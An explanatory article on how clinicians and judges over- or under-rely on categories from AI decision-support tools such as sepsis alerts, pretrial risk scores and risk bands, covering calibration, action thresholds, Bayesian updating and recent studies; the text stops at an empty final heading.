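# Over-reliance on AI decision-support categories in clinical and professional practice

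## What decision-support categories are and what over-reliance means

Decision-support software takes information about a case and gives a professional output to use in deciding what to do. In medicine, and increasingly in courts and public services, this output is often a category, such as a risk band, an alert, a grade on a scan or the name of a disease. The professional still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Over-reliance means following a wrong category when the professional's own assessment or the available evidence would have led to a better decision. The opposite error is to ignore a correct category, which also does harm. Much of the research is about which of these errors is occurring and how often.

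A model called COMPOSER reads the electronic health records of emergency department patients in San Diego and estimates whether they are developing sepsis, a disordered response to infection that can damage the organs. If the model triggers an alert, the nurse sees an advisory in the patient's chart and picks a response: "No Infection Suspected", "Sepsis Treatment/Workup in Progress" or "Will Notify MD Immediately". In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) give the example of an 80-year-old man. Their regression puts his expected wait from triage to antibiotics at 14.5 hours if the nurse picks the first response and 7.7 hours if she picks the last. The nurse's choice doesn't account for the whole difference, since nurses presumably call the doctor sooner for patients who look worse.

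*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) studies how judges respond to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk tool. It includes a sample sheet for a 23-year-old man arrested for public intoxication who has missed two or more court dates in the past two years. The sheet gives his record, mostly as yes-or-no answers, followed by scores for failure to appear and new criminal activity and a flag for violence. It then lists release conditions, ranging from none to electronic monitoring and home detention.

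*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial of the PSA at real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A fixed formula combines the scores with local considerations to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. The judge gets a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the supporting history, and may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. Under state law, the judge must also weigh matters the PSA leaves out, such as ties to the community, and the prosecutor sometimes adds details of the arrest. Judges in a later trial in four Utah counties had less information. According to *Triage Score* (2026), they made the first release decision from paper files alone: the charges, a police affidavit, any criminal-history search they chose to run and, in cases assigned to include it,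 the PSA.

The nurse can look at the man in the bed, and the Dane County judge can hear about the arrest. Both have information that the software lacks, so they sometimes have reason to depart from its output, but it is hard to know when.

### The forms an output takes

Five forms account for most of the outputs that researchers have studied.

- An alert appears when a case meets some criterion and is otherwise absent. The COMPOSER advisory is an alert, and a nurse whose patient does not trigger it sees nothing.
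- A risk band gives a name to a stretch of a numerical score. COMPOSER's score runs from 0 to 11, and *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* labels patients at 6 or more "sepsis probable" and the rest "sepsis possible". A patient at 6 and a patient at 11 therefore carry the same label.
- A grade places a scan on a clinical scale. One entry in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the list that the US Food and Drug Administration keeps of authorised products, is StrokeSENS ASPECTS, which takes its name from a ten-point scale for early stroke damage on a brain CT.
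- A marked region points to a place in an image. In colonoscopy, detection software picks out suspected polyps during the procedure, and the doctor decides whether each one is real. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the trials of it.
- A named diagnosis in text comes from a language model such as GPT-4. Sánchez also covers a randomised trial in which physicians could consult GPT-4 while they worked through written cases.

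These forms differ in how far they go towards telling the professional what to do. The PSA's six-level score for failure to appear describes a risk and leaves the response open, whereas the Dane County formula turns the same score into "cash bail". The FDA drew a similar distinction in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency contrasts a "non-directive" risk score with output that directs an action, and allows that the two may be ends of a continuum. At the far end, no professional intervenes. Sánchez cites an autonomous system for diabetic eye disease that works without a specialist checking the images at the point of care. Such a system can be wrong, but there is no specialist at that point to over-rely on it.

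### Two ways for reliance to fail

Over-reliance, as defined above, requires that the output was wrong and that the professional could have reached a better answer. A doctor who follows a wrong label in a case that nobody could have read correctly has made an error, but not one of over-reliance. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct output that would have improved the decision. If the 80-year-old man does have sepsis and the nurse answers the alert with "No Infection Suspected", that is under-reliance, and he may wait hours longer for antibiotics.

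Automation bias is people's tendency to accept automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This tendency is only one possible cause of over-reliance, which occurs in a particular decision. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, warns clinicians that automation bias grows under time pressure and heavy workload, conditions that hospitals often buy these tools to relieve. The agency distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly, especially one that rarely fails. It also lists confirmation bias, which may lead a clinician to check an output less carefully when it matches what she already suspected.

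Over-reliance leads to two kinds of mistakes. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a doctor starts antibiotics because an alert fired for a patient without an infection. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when the lack of an alert reassures a nurse who would otherwise have noticed that a patient was septic. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because hospital records show how staff responded to each alert, and when no alert fires there is no response to record. The absence of an alert also does not always indicate a low score, since COMPOSER reduces false alarms by marking patients who differ too much from its training data as "indeterminate".

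Commission errors can also go unmeasured. Boussina and colleagues measured outcomes only in patients who turned out to have sepsis, and they acknowledge that they did not evaluate the alert's effect on patients without sepsis, including any unnecessary antibiotics.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

Hospitals and courts can easily count how often staff go along with a system, but the count is a poor measure of reliance. Suppose a system gives a yes-or-no output in 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. The professional follows 88 of the right outputs and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The total of 96 doesn't show how often the professional followed the system when it was wrong.

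| | Professional follows | Professional rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output right | 88 (sound reliance) | 2 (under-reliance) | 90 |
| Output wrong | 8 (over-reliance, if a better answer was within reach) | 2 (sound rejection) | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

Agreement is 96%, which could reflect either healthy trust in a good tool or rubber-stamping. The bottom row of the table does not show that the professional followed 8 of the system's 10 errors, or 80%. It also does not show that the professional corrected two errors by rejecting wrong outputs and introduced two by rejecting right ones. The final decisions are therefore correct 90 times, the same as if the system had acted alone.

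Other patterns of reliance produce the same 96% agreement rate. A professional who follows all 90 right outputs and 6 of the wrong ones ends with 94 correct decisions. One who follows 86 right outputs and all 10 wrong ones ends with 86. If the system happened to be right in 96 cases, a professional could agree with it 96% of the time and never follow an error. A high agreement rate alone therefore cannot show whether a professional over-relies on the system.

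Even the 80% may overstate over-reliance. If the professional would have misjudged three of those eight cases without the output, and nothing else in the file contradicted it, only five count as over-reliance. Checking this requires knowing what people decide without the output, which is the main reason researchers randomise who sees it.

The Dane County trial allows that comparison because Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, computed the PSA recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it. When their counts are added up, the decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases with the printout and 69.9% of the 943 without it. Most of the agreement would have occurred without the printout, because the decision and the recommendation were often based on the same criminal record. The printout accounts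 for about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Judges who saw the recommendation still departed from it in roughly a quarter of cases, more often towards leniency. In 162 cases they gave a signature bond where the formula had called for cash bail, and in 70 they did the reverse.

None of this shows whether the judges were right to change their decisions or to keep them. Answering that requires filling in the rows of the table, which is often difficult in practice. If a judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment still lets them estimate the difference in error rates between judges with the PSA and judges without it, but not the error rate of either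 group. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem by using cases with known answers and deliberately including wrong outputs, but they are less realistic.

### History

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied pilots' use of cockpit automation, coined the term for the habit of relying on automated cues instead of searching for information oneself. They distinguished omission errors from commission errors in flight-simulator experiments. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Clinical researchers began studying over-reliance as computers started to interpret electrocardiograms and mark mammograms. By 2012 Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt had published a systematic review of automation bias that covered studies from healthcare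 and other fields.

### How widely professionals use these tools

The best recent figures for American doctors come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 physicians answered in January and February 2026. The association announced in a press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. In the survey report, that 81% consists of 72% who named at least one use in their practice and 9% who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offers. The 72% is the right figure to compare with 2023's 38%, though only roughly, because the association has changed the questions between surveys.

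Most of that use has little to do with decision-support categories. The most common application, at 39%, is summarising research and standards of care, followed by notes, billing codes and chart summaries. Only 17% of physicians reported using AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Among physicians who considered a given use relevant to their practice, 45% expected to have assistive diagnosis in place by the end of 2026, and 41% expected to have tools that predict health risks, quality gaps and treatment outcomes. These self-reports could well miss some exposure, because a doctor may not think of a sepsis alert in the hospital record as AI, and the survey did not include nurses, who receive the alerts in San Diego.

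The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) gives the FDA's own total in June 2026 as approximately 1,450 devices authorised since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 by September. The FDA's list includes a portable MRI scanner as well as software that triages suspected strokes, so these totals don't measure the number of decision-support categories. They also don't show how much the devices are used, because the list only records permission to sell them. A device can be listed without anyone having checked whether it improves patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every device on the market by December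 2025 and found three that had been tested this way.

The FDA also describes the list as not comprehensive, because staff compile it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. According to The Medical Futurist, it contained no device built on generative AI as of September 2026, so physicians who consult a general-purpose chatbot about a diagnosis are using something the list does not cover. Congress has also exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition for that exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that the software must enable the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not depend on whether a nurse with a full department, or a judge with a stack of paper files, actually carries out that review.

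## How a model turns a case into a category

People and software produce a category in several steps. Someone chooses an outcome to predict and labels past cases by whether it occurred. Software fits a model to those cases, and the model computes a risk score for each new one. The score may not match how often the outcome actually happens. A threshold then divides the scores into bands, and the screen shows the band for that case. Each step loses information about the case, and a professional who sees only the label cannot recover it.

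Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, compared two systems that estimated the chance of dying in hospital for intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain. One was a conventional prediction model trained on 1,016 patients whose outcomes were known. The other was ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, which had no such training. The researchers tested both on another 435 patients, 86 of whom died.

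### Choosing what to predict

Death in hospital is a convenient outcome because the records show it reliably, but it does not capture how well survivors recover. Many people who survive a brain haemorrhage live with serious disability, and a patient who goes home unable to speak gets the same label as one who recovers fully. Training on those labels does not teach a model to distinguish between these two patients.

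Sometimes a model predicts a convenient stand-in for the outcome that matters. In a well-known 2019 study, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, they had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

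The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so anyone who checked it against its own target would have found little wrong. The mistake was in the target itself, a problem known as "proxy-label misspecification", which Sánchez lists among the characteristic errors of algorithmic decision support. A doctor who sees "high risk" in a care-management programme will probably take it to mean that the patient is very ill, and she could not tell from the label that it refers to spending.

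Past decisions are also used as a stand-in for the best ones. In fertility treatment, doctors adjust hormone doses daily, and researchers have trained models on the doses they chose. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, point out that what doctors prescribed was not necessarily the best treatment. A model that perfectly matches their prescriptions will also repeat their mistakes.

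### Computing and calibrating the score

Both of Kuo and colleagues' systems received the same 18 facts about each patient, recorded on admission to intensive care. They included the size of the pupils, how the patient responded to speech, and whether the patient needed drugs to keep up blood pressure. Anything else a nurse noticed, and anything that happened after admission, had no effect on the score. The score also doesn't show which facts produced it. One patient might score 0.3 mainly because of unresponsive pupils, and another might score the same because of several moderate problems.

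A score is commonly measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The trained model had an AUC of 0.913. ChatGPT's was between 0.861 and 0.874, depending on the wording of the prompt, so it ranked the patients somewhat less well than the trained model but far better than chance.

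A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Halving every score, for example, would not change the ranking or the AUC, but a patient with a 40% chance of dying would appear to have a 20% chance. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Researchers check this by grouping patients with similar scores and counting how many had the outcome. In a group given a risk of about 20%, about 20% should have had it.

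Kuo and colleagues did not formally test calibration, but their results show a large calibration problem in ChatGPT's scores. They first flagged every patient with a score of at least 0.5. Based on the percentages they report, the trained model flagged about 67 of the 435 patients, and 50 of those 67 died. ChatGPT flagged about 301 when its prompt included example cases. If its scores had been calibrated, at least half of those 301 patients should have died, but only 86 of all 435 patients did. The example cases were all patients who had died, which may have pushed the scores up, although ChatGPT still flagged about 237 patients when the prompt had no examples.

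The cut-off that best balanced identifying patients who died against flagging survivors was 0.16 for the trained model and between 0.74 and 0.88 for ChatGPT. Although both systems rank patients fairly well, a hospital that switched from one to the other and kept its old threshold would be using a very different definition of "high risk". Recalibrating on local patients can fix this if someone checks the calibration. Calibration can also decay after a system goes into use. Sánchez notes that this happened to one deployed sepsis model and that routine use did not reveal it.

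Even a calibrated score describes a group of patients with similar recorded facts. If half the patients scored at 20% have a true risk of 5% and the other half have a true risk of 35%, the score is still calibrated. A clinician who can tell the two halves apart at the bedside has good reason to depart from the score.

### Where the threshold should go

The balanced cut-off gives equal weight to the share of deaths caught and the share of survivors left unflagged. It doesn't account for what staff will do to patients who score above it. A threshold for action should depend on how much the action helps people who have the condition and how much it harms people who don't.

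Let p be the probability that a patient has the condition. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has it, compared with leaving that person untreated, and let H be the harm of treating someone who does not have it. Treating the patient brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. Treatment is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging gives the probability at which the two are equal, the action threshold p*:

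p* = H / (H + B)

If H is 1 and B is 9, p* is 10%. A hospital might then label everyone above 10% as "high" and advise treatment. The table gives the expected benefit minus the expected harm for three patients, with H at 1 and with H at 3.

| Probability of the condition | Label with the cut-off at 10% | Net benefit of treating, H = 1 | Net benefit of treating, H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Low | −0.10 | −1.92 |
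| 11% | High | +0.10 | −1.68 |
| 80% | High | +7.00 | +6.60 |

With H at 1, the patients at 9% and 11% get opposite labels even though they are in almost the same position. Treatment does slightly more harm than good at 9% and slightly more good than harm at 11%. The patients at 11% and 80% get the same label, although the one at 80% stands to gain 70 times as much from treatment.

A mistake close to the threshold does little harm as long as H and B are right for the patient, but often they won't be. Suppose the treatment is a drug that can cause bleeding, and the patient at 11% has a stomach ulcer, so her H is 3. Her own threshold is then 3/(3 + 9), or 25%, and a doctor who treats her because the screen shows "high" will, on average, do her more harm than good. A patient with the same ulcer and an 80% probability should still have the drug. The doctor knows about the ulcer but can't use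 that knowledge properly, because both patients are shown as "high".

The formula also works in reverse, so any threshold on a calibrated probability implies a ratio of harm to benefit, even if nobody considered it. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a prototype that warns cardiologists when a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. The prototype recommends routine checks for patients whose predicted risk is low, defined as 0 to 33%. A cut-off of one in three implies that the harm of stepping up care for a patient who does not need it is half the benefit of stepping it up for one who does. That seems a high estimate of the harm of closer monitoring, although a clinic with very few appointments might accept it.

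Sometimes B is close to zero. After treatment for ovarian cancer, a rise in a blood marker called CA-125 can signal a relapse before the patient feels anything. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which some women restarted treatment as soon as the marker rose and others waited for a clinical or symptomatic relapse. Early treatment did not improve overall survival. In the formula, a B of zero makes p* equal to 1, so no predicted risk of relapse, however high, would justify treating on the marker alone. Even an early, accurate alert could leave the doctor with nothing useful to do. For AI models in ovarian health in general, Liu and colleagues found little evidence that tied outputs to preset action thresholds and tested the consequences.

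### What reaches the screen

The heart-failure prototype shows the percentage as well as the recommendation, so a cardiologist can see that a patient at 32% is almost out of the low band. It recalculates the risk whenever new blood measurements arrive. The label "low" alone would not show how close the patient is to the edge of the band, how old the measurements are, or whether anyone has checked the model's calibration on local patients.

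Some designers add an explanation to try to restore part of what the score leaves out. Haas and colleagues showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular professionals three explanations of the same prediction. One was a chart of how much each blood measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk. Another described what would have to be different for the prediction to change, and the last gave a short rule that was enough to produce it. Most participants preferred the chart and found the short rule too superficial. With the chart, a doctor could see, for instance, that a score depends on one odd potassium reading, and repeat the test. She could not tell from it whether the score is calibrated or whether the threshold suits the patient.

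### Cases that fit none of the labels

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one class from a fixed list. Suppose the list for breathless patients contains only pneumonia and heart failure. The model computes a raw score for each, say 2 for pneumonia and −1 for heart failure. A standard formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The probabilities here are 95% for pneumonia and 5% for heart failure.

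A model that can only choose between pneumonia and one other disease has what engineers call a closed label set, and its two probabilities always add up to 100%. If the patient actually has a blood clot in the lung, the model cannot output "blood clot" or "neither", and it may still give pneumonia 95%. This means only that pneumonia fits the data far better than the other disease on the list, but a doctor could easily read it as a 95% chance that the patient has pneumonia. One way to address the problem is to return "indeterminate" for unfamiliar patients, as COMPOSER does.

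In *PolypSAM-Open*, Hasan, Shahriar and colleagues (2026) tested a related failure in colonoscopy. Their software outlines polyps, the growths that doctors look for in the bowel. They took a general medical imaging model and trained it further in the standard way, using only images that contained polyps. Then they gave it 590 images of surgical instruments, such as wire snares and biopsy forceps, which are common during the procedure but which the training images had not prepared it for.

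A safe system would rate the instruments as less familiar than polyps. The researchers measured this with an AUC, where 0.5 is again chance. The standard model scored 0.4263, which means that, given a random instrument image and a random polyp image, it would rank the instrument as more familiar more often than not. In the examples the researchers looked at, it often outlined the instrument as if it were a polyp.

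Hasan and colleagues found that an improved version of their software was mostly confident about these outlines too. Two common measures of confidence, both computed from the outline, separated instruments from polyps with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52, barely better than chance. The software's confidence would therefore give an endoscopist almost no warning of these errors. The researchers attribute this to the sharp edges of metal tools, which are easy to outline confidently.

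The improved version adds a separate check. During training, the software learns to place polyp images close together in an internal space and to push images of random noise away from them. It then flags any new image that lands too far from the polyps. This raised the AUC for instruments to 0.9535, although the training included no instruments. The flag needs its own threshold. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real polyps catches 79% of instruments, and one that wrongly flags 10% catches 84%.

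The experiment was somewhat artificial because the researchers drew a box around each instrument before the software outlined it, to imitate an earlier detection step that had already made a mistake. No endoscopists took part, so the study is evidence about the software's errors, not about whether doctors would believe them. A doctor who inserted a wire snare and can see it on the monitor seems unlikely to mistake it for a polyp. An unfamiliar disease on a scan would be much harder to notice.

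### The dispute over suicide-risk bands

Mental health staff in Britain have often sorted patients into low, medium and high risk of suicide, usually with a questionnaire or checklist and no AI. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, advises against this for people who have self-harmed and explains why in *Rationale and impact*. Under its guideline, staff should not use these categories, or any risk scale, to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can be discharged.

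The committee behind the guideline concluded that the tools cannot predict accurately, and that withholding care based on an inaccurate prediction could lead to more self-harm and distress. It also objected to the bands because a label of "low" implies that risk is static, when it can change quickly, and staff may then miss a new danger. The committee accepted that bands might help clinicians communicate but judged that the harms outweighed this benefit. It recommended that staff instead assess each person's needs and safety, and that mental health professionals also write a "risk formulation", an account that puts the danger in the context of the person's strengths and difficulties.

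This advice rests on less research than its firmness might suggest. NICE's *Self-harm* (2022), the evidence review for these recommendations, found no evidence on how effective the tools were. The studies it included mostly compared assessments by different kinds of staff. The committee relied largely on its members' experience, including their experience of services that offered some treatments only to people rated "high". The review's question covered machine learning, but the committee noted a lack of evidence on it. The committee decided against recommending more research because new findings were unlikely to change practice.

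*Staying safe from suicide*, NHS England's April 2025 guidance, calls static risk bands "unacceptable". Its central statistic is that 80% of patients in contact with mental health services who die by suicide had been rated "low" or "no" risk at their last contact. The guidance presents this as proof that prediction tools and bands don't work.

The statistic doesn't quite prove that. Suppose staff rate 5,000 patients "high" and 95,000 "low", and 100 of them die by suicide, 80 from the low group. The death rate is 0.4% in the high group and about 0.08% in the low group. Patients rated "high" are therefore at nearly five times the risk, even though 80% of the deaths occur in the low group. The example does support the advice about access to care. A service that treated only the high group would miss 80 of the 100 people who died, and 4,980 of the 5,000 people it treated would not have died by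 suicide even without treatment.

The action threshold helps to explain this. A careful conversation and a safety plan do little harm to someone who turns out not to need them, and they could save the life of someone who does. H is tiny compared with B, so p* may well be lower than the risk of everyone in the low group. In that case everybody should get the conversation, whatever their band. The argument is weaker when staff are short of time, because seeing one patient means not seeing another, and H should include the resulting harm to the patient who isn't seen.

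Ouaret Sorr and Ryland (2026), in *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, start from a shortage of assessments. They cite a British study in which up to 30% of patients who came to hospital after self-harm got no psychosocial assessment. Hospitals are already choosing whom to see, and without a tool they rely on unaided judgement. OxSATS, the Oxford Suicide Assessment Tool for Self-Harm, is a newer kind of tool. Its developers used Swedish records of 53,172 people who had self-harmed. It uses 11 facts about a patient to estimate the probability of suicide within 6 and 12 months, and gives a percentage without a risk band.

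The researchers interviewed 15 NHS doctors and nurses, each of whom tried OxSATS on two invented patients. Eleven preferred percentages to labels, and some criticised the labels as misleading and outdated. But they wanted help understanding what a given percentage meant. They liked a version that asked them to picture 100 patients with the same profile and told them how many were expected to die within six months. They could not agree on the percentage at which to become concerned.

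Removing the label did not end clinicians' worry about over-reliance. Ten of the 15 feared that structured tools could detract from clinical reasoning, and several thought junior colleagues were most at risk. Nine pointed out that OxSATS omits factors such as social support and current suicidal thoughts. More than half thought it underestimated the danger for the higher-risk hypothetical patient. Some also suggested using it to screen out lower-risk patients, which is close to the practice that NICE wants to end. The participants were mostly senior clinicians, eight of them in Oxford, and they had only just been introduced to the tool. Their answers are a guide to what clinicians like, but provide little evidence of how they would decide with a real patient.

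### The case for bands

Bands are quick to use. A nurse in a full department can act on "high", whereas a figure such as 0.4% means little until someone explains what is normal and how to respond. The emergency clinicians in the OxSATS interviews valued the tool as a possible way to decide which patients mental health staff should see first, which requires a cut-off or a ranking.

Bands can also make decisions more consistent. Ouaret Sorr and Ryland found that clinicians who read identical descriptions disagreed about which facts mattered most, and even about which patient was in more danger. A fixed rule gives two identical records the same label, whoever is on duty. If that label is wrong, every clinician who follows it makes the same mistake.

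The best argument for categories is probably their link to action. A doctor has to either treat a patient or not, so somebody has to set a threshold. If the screen shows only a percentage, each doctor sets her own, and the OxSATS interviews suggest that these thresholds would differ. If a hospital publishes its threshold, staff can work out what balance of harm and benefit it implies and argue for a different one. Showing the percentage beside the band, as the heart-failure prototype does, keeps most of these advantages and lets a doctor notice when a patient is close to the threshold.

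The clinicians in the OxSATS study favoured letting each service set its own thresholds, based on its capacity, its patients and its tolerance for risk. That would be consistent with the formula, since H is larger where appointments are scarce. But a patient rated "high" in one city could then lose the label by moving to another, even if her condition hadn't changed.

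## How professionals weigh a category against their own assessment

Professionals have usually seen the patient or read the file before they see the system's category, so they already have their own estimate. The category is one more piece of evidence, and how far it should change their estimate depends on what they believed before and on how often the system gives that category to people with and without the condition.

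### How far a category should move an estimate

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a yes-or-no flag. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of an infection at 30%, and the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 patients like hers, the results would look like this:

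| | Infection | No infection | Total | Share with infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 70 | 310 | 77% |
| Not flagged | 60 | 630 | 690 | 9% |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |

A flag should therefore raise her estimate from 30% to about 77%, and the absence of a flag should lower it to about 9%. This way of revising a probability is called Bayes' rule. A doctor underuses the flag if she stays at 30%, and relies on it too much if she becomes nearly certain, since 70 of the flags are false alarms.

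A flagged patient's chance of infection depends heavily on the starting estimate. If only 2% of patients had the infection, the same software would flag 16 infected patients and 98 uninfected ones out of 1,000, so a flagged patient would have a 14% chance of infection.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. The software flags 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others, so a flag is eight times as common among the infected. Multiplying the odds by eight gives 24 to 7, which is 77% again. Statisticians call this factor of eight a likelihood ratio. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own ratio.

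### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose a second program with the same sensitivity and specificity also flags the patient. If the two programs make their mistakes independently, the doctor should multiply the odds by eight again, which gives 192 to 7, or a probability of about 96%.

But if the second program analyses the same data in the same way, it will raise a flag whenever the first one does, so its flag adds no information and the estimate should stay at 77%. A doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will still arrive at 96%, and will believe that about 4 in 100 such patients are free of infection when the real figure is 23. If the programs share only some of their data, the estimate should be between 77% and 96%.

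The flag can also overlap with the doctor's own assessment. If a blood result helped her reach 30%, and the software uses the same result, part of the flag repeats something she has already counted. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists wrongly treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information, and also gave the predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

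### Weight of advice

When the advice is a number, researchers often measure its influence by the share of the distance that a person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor's first estimate is 30, the software gives 80 and her final estimate is 60. She has moved 30 of the 50 points towards the software's figure, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. Moving halfway is sensible if the advice is independent of her own judgement and about as accurate.

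*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3, meaning they moved about 30% of the way from their own estimate toward the advice. It also cites a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave an algorithm's advice a weight of about 0.54.

The measure is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate, and it can give odd results if the two are close. For example, a doctor who starts at 30, is advised 32 and ends at 36 has a weight of 3. The measure also requires a first estimate, which most software doesn't collect, and stating an opinion may make people more attached to it.

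A bigger problem is that a category such as "positive" provides no number to put in the formula. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied what people do in that situation. They asked 377 US residents to estimate from photographs of faces the chance that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI message, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates.

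Under Bayes' rule, someone who is nearly certain should change their estimate only a little after any message. Participants instead changed their estimates most when the message contradicted a near-certain belief, and hardly changed them when it agreed with a firm one. On average, an "Over 21" message stopped having an effect once a participant already put the probability that the person was over 21 above about 62%. Participants may have taken the message as a claim they already accepted, which gave them nothing to revise. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers told participants how accurate the AI was. However, the participants were lay people guessing ages for a small bonus, and only about half of them showed a clear point at which agreement stopped having an effect.

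### Danish doctors and urinary tract infections

*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested whether doctors respond differently to the same result when it comes from AI. In late 2025, the researchers recruited 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. Each doctor read six descriptions of fictional women with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each one, the doctors estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result, which the researchers had chosen at random, and answered both questions again.

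For 193 of the doctors, the result came from a urine dipstick, a cheap test they use all the time. For the other 179, it came from an imaginary AI tool that predicts the laboratory culture result from the patient's medical history and current dipstick result. The researchers asked these doctors to assume that the tool was clinically approved. They gave both groups the same accuracy figures, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

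Doctors changed their estimates by an average of about 18 percentage points after a dipstick result and about 11 points after an AI result, a 41% smaller change. Much of the gap came from doctors who barely responded to the AI. The researchers classed doctors as non-adopters if their estimates changed by less than three percentage points in at least four of the six cases. Non-adopters made up 34.1% of the AI group and 6.7% of the dipstick group.

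The doctors who did use the AI had a different problem. With these accuracy figures, a positive result doubles the odds of infection, while a negative result divides them by three. A negative result is therefore stronger evidence, and doctors should change their estimates more after one. Huang and colleagues fitted an equation to the doctors' answers to see whether they did. The table applies that equation to a doctor who initially puts the chance of infection at 30%.

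| | Estimate after a positive result | Estimate after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 46% | 13% |
| Dipstick group | 51% | 13% |
| AI group | 47% | 21% |
| AI group without the non-adopters | 54% | 18% |

After a negative result, the dipstick group's estimates were close to correct, but the AI group's stayed too high, even excluding non-adopters. Huang and colleagues found that doctors treated positive and negative AI results as equally strong evidence. The groups probably differed because medical training teaches that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection. Doctors had no such rule for the AI tool, and giving them its sensitivity and specificity did not make up for that.

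This also affected treatment. When doctors had planned to prescribe antibiotics and then saw a negative result, those in the dipstick group dropped the prescription 40% of the time, and those in the AI group were about 15 percentage points less likely to do so. After a positive result, prescribing did not differ significantly between the groups.

#### Did doctors count the dipstick twice?

Every doctor then assessed three more patients, all with mild symptoms, and for each one saw a dipstick result and an AI result that agreed. The researchers told some doctors that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result, and told the others that it had not. If the tool had already made good use of the dipstick result, seeing that result as well should not have changed the doctor's assessment.

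Doctors moved by about 21 points in both groups, with a difference of 0.2 points between the groups. They responded to repeated evidence about as strongly as to new evidence.

Huang and colleagues also compared how the same doctors handled similar patients with and without the redundant dipstick. When a positive dipstick appeared beside a positive AI result, prescribing rose from 8.5% to roughly 17%. This comparison is weaker than the others because it uses only 130 answers and the cases with the AI result alone always came first. All the patients were at low risk, so a fall in prescribing after a redundant negative result would have been hard to detect.

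More than three-quarters of the doctors still thought it important to see the dipstick result separately, but fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI. Showing it to them separately could therefore make double counting more likely.

#### Was it a mistake to discount the AI?

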